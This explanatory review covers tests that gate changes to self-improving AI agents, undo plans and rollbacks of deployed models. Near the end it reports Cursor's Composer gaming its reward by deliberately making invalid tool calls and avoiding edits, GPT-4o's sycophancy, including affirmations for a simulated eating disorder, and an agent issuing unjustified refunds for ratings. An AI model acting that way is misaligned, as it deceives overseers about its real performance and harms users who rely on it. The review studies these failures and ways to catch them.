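Routing is meant for cases like DeepSeek V4 Flash on MedAgentBench-v2. GRASP raised its success rate on familiar task types from 20.4% to 30.9% (10.5 points) but lowered it on new (OOD) task types from 83.6% to 67.0% (16.6 points).

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. By the break-even rule from the theory section, routing pays if

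0.95/0.05 > ((1 − p)/p) × (10.5/16.6)

where p is the share of inputs that are OOD. This holds once p is above about 3%. If 10% of inputs were OOD, routing would raise the average success rate by 1.1 points. Rolling back to the base agent for every input would pay only if more than 39% of inputs were OOD.

Nobody has tested a detector on these tasks, and the assumed accuracy may be too optimistic. New task types within one record system resemble the new kinds of request in CLINC150, where the likelihood ratio wrongly flagged 38% of familiar requests when it caught 95% of the new ones. At those rates, routing would help only if more than 20% of inputs were OOD.

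Variation between training runs matters even more. With five runs and a standard deviation of 22.5 points, the standard error of the average OOD score is about 10 points. The break-even share would rise from 3% to about 8% if the base agent's true lead were 10 points smaller, and fall to 2% if it were 10 points larger.

An operator would also deploy the library from one run, not the average of five. A library one standard deviation above the average would solve 89.5% of the OOD tasks, more than the base agent, so sending those tasks back to the base agent would reduce the number solved. A library one standard deviation below the average would solve only 44.5%. The operator would have to test the chosen library to find out whether the fallback helps.

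### The same gate on other methods

To find out whether any method would benefit from such a gate, Moll and colleagues added it to five others. Sequential memory and batch memory store notes about failures. ExpeL extracts rules, SkillX stores skills from successful attempts, and Evo-MedAgent keeps records of past cases alongside general lessons. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench, where the base agent scored 40.6% on familiar task types and 8.7% on new ones:

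| Method | Familiar types, no gate | Familiar types, gate | New types, no gate | New types, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 41.2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Batch memory | 34.4 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| ExpeL | 49.1 | 52.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| SkillX | 53.1 | 57.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8 | 69.4 | 31.3 | 30.7 |

The gate improved all five methods on familiar task types, by an average of 5.7 points, but made almost no difference on new types. Giving each method four candidates to choose from, as GRASP has, helped batch memory, but every method still scored far below GRASP. Moll and colleagues conclude that transfer to new task types requires both a gate and a small library that the agent can revise and prune.

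This experiment doesn't show whether a gate protects against losses on new task types, because all five methods did better than the base agent on those types without one. A better test would use DeepSeek V4 Flash on MedAgentBench-v2, where the base agent scored 83.6% on the new types and the ungated methods scored as low as 28.0% (SkillX). Moll and colleagues did not test the gated versions in that setting.

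### Testing a change by betting on it

A gate that accepts every higher score will often accept changes that scored higher by luck. Suppose a proposed change is worthless, and the old and new versions get different results on ten test tasks. The new version will win more than five of them 38% of the time. An agent that proposed 20 such changes would accept seven or eight on average.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a stricter test. PACE runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores any task that both pass or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current wealth, each time the versions disagree, that the new version is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. In this invented run, the new version wins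 ten times and loses once:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

PACE accepts the change at the eleventh disagreement. Without the loss, it would have accepted the change after eight wins. If wins and losses had alternated, each win-loss pair would have multiplied the wealth by 0.75, leaving less than 0.06 after ten pairs.

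If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even though PACE checks the result after every task. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate would lose its guarantee if the agent kept checking and stopped at the first favourable result.

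The guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposed 100 worthless changes, PACE could accept up to five on average. The guarantee also assumes that the bets are fair given everything that came before. An agent that repeatedly reads its failures on the same 40 test tasks may write changes that suit those tasks in particular. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this reuse as a question for experiments.

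The test can also miss real improvements. When PACE bets half of its wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. PACE will therefore usually reject a change that wins 60%, however many tasks are available. Betting a fifth of the wealth would allow the test to accept such a change, but it would need about 150 disagreements to do so.

In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn gave small models a deliberately harmful instruction that the agent could remove, along with other changes that did little. In another, no large improvement was available and random sampling made the scores noisy. A separate set of tasks showed which accepted changes were real improvements:

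| Experiment and model | Gate | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, 3B | Higher score wins | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No large gain available, 0.5B | Higher score wins | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |

The 20-point difference in the first experiment is within the variation between runs, since the simple gate's result had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs. The number of useless changes is clearer evidence. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE. Much of the benefit therefore comes from comparing both versions on the same tasks and requiring strong evidence.

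When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it added about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the simple gate gained 18. All these experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters that edited short prompts to answer mathematics or science questions.

### One error budget for all changes

A stricter gate can limit the chance of ever accepting a bad change, however many the agent proposes. SEA, the system that Sengupta (2026) describes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, spreads one error budget over all the edits that reach its full test. The base model's weights stay fixed, while the agent can change its harness and a small component that chooses between written strategies. If the total budget is δ₀, the k-th harness edit tested may use

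δ_k = δ₀ / (3.39 · k · log²(k + 1))

With a total budget of 5%, the first edit may use 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many edits there are.

Later edits therefore need much stronger evidence. If PACE used these error levels with its usual bets, the first edit would need nine wins in a row, the second 13 and the tenth 21. An agent that proposes many weak edits early makes it harder for a good edit to pass later.

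Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for a control that had the same structure but no active algorithms. With GLM 5.2, the figures were 28 and 24. The gate on harness edits did not contribute to these gains, because Sengupta had switched it off to save time. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for everything else.

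When the gate ran alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept the control's settings. The agent still solved 36 tasks, the highest score in the study and seven more than the control. Two single runs of effectively the same agent therefore differed by more than the full system's advantage of four or five tasks. Sengupta also says the combined guarantees remain unproven when the agent generates the data used to judge it.

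### How much improvement justifies a regression

Even a reliable test needs a rule for weighing gains on failed tasks against losses on others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive one. Let Z be the share of users' tasks that the agent fails, L the contribution of those tasks to the change in its average score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it used to pass. Then

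overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D

Suppose an agent fails 40% of tasks and a change raises its average score on those tasks by 0.20, which adds 0.08 to the overall score. If scores on the other 60% move by an average of 0.10, they lower the overall score by at most 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.02.

In practice, L, D and Z are estimates. If each could be wrong by 0.02, the guaranteed gain becomes (0.08 − 0.02) − 0.62 × 0.12, or about −0.014, so a gate using this rule would reject the change.

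This rule treats every change on tasks the agent passed before as a possible loss, even if the scores went up. Cai and colleagues also give a version that counts only measured losses. If those losses averaged 0.02, with the same margin of error, the guaranteed gain would be about 0.035 and the gate would accept the change.

The guarantees add up over repeated changes. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. This addresses the concern about comparing each version only with its predecessor. However, each accepted change requires new reference data, and confirming a gain takes more test runs as the agent improves. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

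A cautious gate can keep an agent on its base version even when a better one is available. Cai and colleagues had a model try 288 times to improve a harness for data science problems, and tested the attempts on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Only two passed the gate. On separate tasks, about a third of the attempts appeared to meet the target. Some of those were probably lucky, but repeated runs confirmed that one rejected change was an improvement of at least 5.6 points. The gate had estimated that change's contribution on failed tasks at 0.146, above the required 0.05, but with so few tasks the lower bound was only 0.038.

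### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

The gates described so far test changes on whatever tasks the operator has collected. FGSE (Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution), from Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *When Should Agents Remember?*, also looks for tasks on which a change should fail. The agent writes each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. FGSE then applies the lesson temporarily and tests it on three sets of tasks:

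- **Transfer tasks** are ones that the lesson should help with. The average score must rise by at least 3 points.
- **Falsification tasks** look similar but may need different behaviour. The lesson may fail on at most 5% of them.
- **Regression tasks** are ones that the agent already solves. The average loss must be at most 1 point.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one lesson was that a WebShop agent should click "Back to Search" on every results page. Falsification tasks could have caught this mistake. Tasks that need a second search would support the lesson, but a task in which the right product is already on the page would show that the lesson needs a condition. If a lesson helps but fails only in an identifiable kind of case, FGSE narrows its condition once and tests it again.

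In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had produced a large enough gain on the transfer tasks but failed on an average of 23% of the falsification tasks. A gate that tested only for improvement would have accepted them.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of FGSE one at a time:

| Version | Accepted lessons that were harmful | WebArena tasks solved |
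|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No falsification tasks | 10.6% | 37.4% |

Replacing the tests with a language model's judgment lowered the WebArena score further, to 36.7%. The comparisons with other agents are less informative about fallback, because many of those agents used different models.

Tang and colleagues prove that lessons which pass a stricter test, with confidence bounds in place of the measured rates, will with high probability also meet the limits on new tasks drawn in the same way. By default, FGSE uses 16 falsification tasks. A single failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is over the limit, so a lesson has to pass all 16. Even then, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 tasks without a failure.

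### Tasks that the gate never sees

All of these guarantees depend on the test tasks representing the tasks the agent will face. ZayxShawn notes that PACE can't certify improvements that its test tasks don't cover, and it can't detect losses outside them either. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting an amount that depends on how far the tasks have shifted, but the operator then has to know or bound the size of that shift.

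Even a small shift toward unfamiliar tasks can cancel a certified gain. Suppose a change passes the gate and really does raise success on familiar tasks by 5 percentage points. In the worst case, the base agent solves every unfamiliar task and the changed agent solves none, so the change lowers overall performance once unfamiliar tasks make up more than 4.8% of the total. Real losses are usually smaller, but testing only on familiar tasks can't show how much smaller.

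Such a test can also choose the wrong version. Moll and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a skill library that GPT-5.4 had written and compared it with the model's own library on MedAgentBench:

| Library written by | Familiar task types | New task types |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 77.8% |

A gate that compared the two on familiar task types would keep gpt-oss-120b's own library, even if most of the agent's later tasks were of the new types. Adding examples of the new types to the test would fix this, but only for types the operator can anticipate. FGSE's falsification tasks also widen the coverage, but only to the kinds of counterexample the system can construct.

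FGSE continues to restrict lessons after they pass the gate. A lesson affects the agent only when its stated condition matches the current situation. Otherwise, the agent behaves as it would without the lesson. FGSE also records violations and stops retrieving any lesson that causes too many. Removing this monitoring lowered the WebArena success rate by 0.8 points.

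## Undoing a change: recovery tests and rollbacks of deployed models

Any gate will miss some harmful changes, and the operator then has to remove them from an agent already in service. This is fairly easy if the operator saved a complete copy of the agent before the change and can accept losing everything it has learned since. Removing one change and keeping the rest is harder. Neither method undoes what the agent did while the change was in place.

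### Changes without a working undo plan

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that each required it to change a simulated harness, such as by editing a setting or registering a tool, and to write a plan for undoing the change. The plan records whatever the change will overwrite, then uses that record to restore the old state. If the model raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the new state contains only the 60, so the plan must have saved the 30. If the harness had no timeout before, the plan must delete the new one.

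A change counts as undone if the harness returns to a state equivalent to the earlier one, with nothing else altered. The test ignores differences that don't affect behaviour, such as file timestamps. The undo plan must also work from starting states that the model did not see when writing it. It must succeed in all ten states used for feedback and in at least 19 out of 20 states in each of two hidden sets, one of which includes unfamiliar structures such as deeply nested folders.

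Of the 600 changes, 478 did what the task asked and 122 did not. Of the successful changes, 281 came with an undo plan that worked when tested, and 197 had a plan that failed. Sah and colleagues describe all 478 as improving the agent's capability, but they checked only that the requested change was in place, not that the agent then solved more problems.

The largest group of the 197 failures, 75, came from tasks about middleware, and none came from tasks about simple settings. Middleware is a chain of functions that each request passes through in order, so undoing a change to it means restoring the order of the functions as well as their contents.

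The model had up to four tries to repair each failed plan using feedback from the tests, and it repaired none. Writing new plans without feedback rescued six. Yet similar feedback had worked for 114 of 120 plans that the researchers had broken on purpose, so a test with only artificial faults would have made repair look far more reliable than it was.

One obstacle was the limited set of instructions from which the model could build a plan. These covered settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but not middleware, files, network connections or event listeners (code that runs when something happens). The researchers wrote a program that built plans automatically, with full knowledge of the earlier states. It could undo only 48 of the 197 changes with the original instructions, but 191 with a richer set. The other obstacle was vague feedback, which named the affected part of the harness but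 not the values that had failed to return. The table shows how many of the 197 plans the model repaired under each combination:

| Feedback | Original instructions | Richer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 180 |
| Detailed | 38 | 167 |

The richer instructions also led to recovery from 38 of the 48 changes that the original instructions could already undo, so missing instructions can't be the whole explanation. They helped a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, less. Given general feedback on plans for 96 of the changes, Qwen repaired 53 plans and gpt-oss-120b repaired 85.

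A plan can also pass the test and fail later. On 300 new tasks, 179 plans passed when tested in two starting states, but 30 of these proved unreliable across 100 other states. When tested in 20 states, 105 plans passed and all of them were reliable, but 47 others that would have been reliable enough failed the test.

### A full copy or one change among many

The 197 failures show that the model's own plans didn't work, not that the changes were impossible to undo. Sah and colleagues also compared their plans with simply saving the old state. In each test, the agent made a change, the harness then received a second, valid change, and the system had to remove only the earlier one:

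| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full saved copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the earlier change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's generated plans | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo's plans never succeeded where restoring the touched values failed. Sah and colleagues intend the plans for cases where an operator can't save the old values and put them back, but have not shown that they work better there. Both methods did much worse when the second change affected the same part of the harness as the first, such as another item in the same middleware chain.

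The full copy scored zero because it restores the old state exactly, which also erases the second change. An operator falling back to the base agent wants this, because it removes every later change without anyone having to find the one that did the damage. But it also erases facts the agent has stored since, such as a customer's new address.

Neither method restores files, messages or data that the agent changed outside its own harness. EvoUndo tracks files in the agent's sandbox, but not outside services or processes that the harness doesn't manage. Restoring old instructions won't recall an email, reverse a payment or correct a customer's records. Sah and colleagues note that irreversible effects need compensation, such as a refund. Restoring an old memory could add to the harm, because the agent might repeat a payment if the newer memory held the only record of it. The operator therefore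 needs a log that the rollback doesn't change.

### Is there a contamination threshold?

Deleting a bad skill may achieve little if the agent has since written other skills based on it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, argue that this makes damage accumulate until new skills do more harm than good. Their agent worked through 50 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 in five rounds. After each round, it wrote new skills from its attempts and added all of them to its prompt:

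| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 3 | 35 | 68 | 105 | 141 | 179 |
| Tasks solved | 46% | 48% | 60% | 62% | 52% | 50% |

The researchers call the peak a "tipping point". In one example, a faulty skill for resolving Git conflicts led the agent to write two more, for merging and rebasing code. After the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

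The score fell 12.3 points from its peak to round 5. Deleting the eight skills identified as the cause recovered 1.7 points. Deleting those eight and every skill written while they were in the prompt recovered 6.7 points. Most operators couldn't do this second deletion, because existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one. Bad entries are also hard to find. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites research in which even the best models scored only about 55% at noticing that a memory was no longer valid.

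Shang and colleagues conclude that no later repair can restore the earlier performance, but their experiment supports this only for deletion. The skills are text files, so restoring a saved copy of the round 3 library would bring back the agent that scored 62%, apart from random variation, though they did not test this.

The evidence for a threshold at about 105 skills is weak. It comes from one model and one series of five rounds, with confidence intervals about 30 points wide. The overall score was higher in round 3 than in round 2, but the results by difficulty add up to 31 solved tasks in round 2 and 30 in round 3, so the peak may have come in round 2, at 68 skills. Deletion recovered 1.7 points, or about one task. Some decline as the library grows is more believable, because Song and colleagues also found that two memory systems became harmful as they grew. But the right size for a library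 probably depends on the model, the tasks and the quality of the skills. With a gate on new skills, the same agent improved in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills.

Returning to the base agent would have lowered performance even when the overgrown library was at its worst. In round 5, the agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 46% for the agent with its three starting skills. On 200 simpler command-line tasks from another benchmark, the scores were 65.5% and 57.5%, respectively. The best version to restore would have been an intermediate one.

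### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rollbacks of deployed products show how long it takes to notice a problem and reverse it. The evidence comes mainly from the companies, which choose what to report. It also usually lacks a comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to users if the company had kept the update.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented rollbacks of a deployed model. People, not the model itself, made the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been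 limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

The update generally scored well on standard tests, and in an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

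VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what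 went wrong* (2025). The faulty version was therefore in full service for about three days before the rollback started.

The rollback restored the previous release of GPT-4o, so it removed only the latest update and kept all earlier tuning. OpenAI has not published measurements of sycophancy before the update, while it was live and after the rollback, so the size of the recovery is unknown. The rollback also could not reverse the effects of advice that people had already followed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

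Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if A/B tests looked good. A self-improving agent that learns from ratings could fail in the same way, like the customer service agent that learned to issue unjustified refunds because they earned high ratings.

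### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, again made by people. They affected the harness and settings rather than the model's weights:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
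| Lower default reasoning effort, for faster replies | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it every turn | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Harness changes are easy to reverse, but these lasted between four days and almost five weeks because it took time to link the complaints to a cause. The changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish it from ordinary variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the clearing bug hard to reproduce.

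The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It now plans to test every prompt change broadly and to release riskier changes gradually.

The 3% drop is the only quality loss the account quantifies. In Anthropic's tests, the agent had also been slightly less intelligent at the lower effort setting. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from users' complaints, and users who complain may not be typical. Anthropic didn't report how much quality recovered after each reversal.

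### An agent that learns from its users

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is closer to a self-improving agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must pass tests for significant regressions before release. In an A/B test, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, while delays fell by 10.3%. The paper doesn't report the number of users or the margin of error, and the test measured ordinary use rather than performance on unfamiliar tasks.

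Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. The training system originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it earned no penalty for code that it didn't write. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was editing less and less.

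In both cases the team corrected the reward and kept training. Rolling back only the weights would have left the agent with the same incentive to relearn the trick. Rapid releases also make it harder to choose a version to restore. If Composer had a fault that took two days to notice, as the GPT-4o problem did, up to nine or ten newer versions could already have been built on the faulty one.

### Effects that outlast a rollback

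A fault can also survive in data that a withdrawn version helped to produce. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators later traced much of this usage to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned them about 78 times as often as other answers did.

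In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model picks up a habit from a reward, writes answers that contain it, and passes it on when those answers become training data.

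OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff then added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to suppress the habit.

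The instruction became public when OpenAI released Codex's code. OpenAI published its explanation later the same week, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Without that disclosure, outsiders might never have learned that the habit had continued after the feature that encouraged it was gone.

An agent that trains on its own answers could pass on a more serious fault in the same way. Its operator would have to restore the old weights and remove the answers the faulty version wrote, or the next round of training might bring the fault back.
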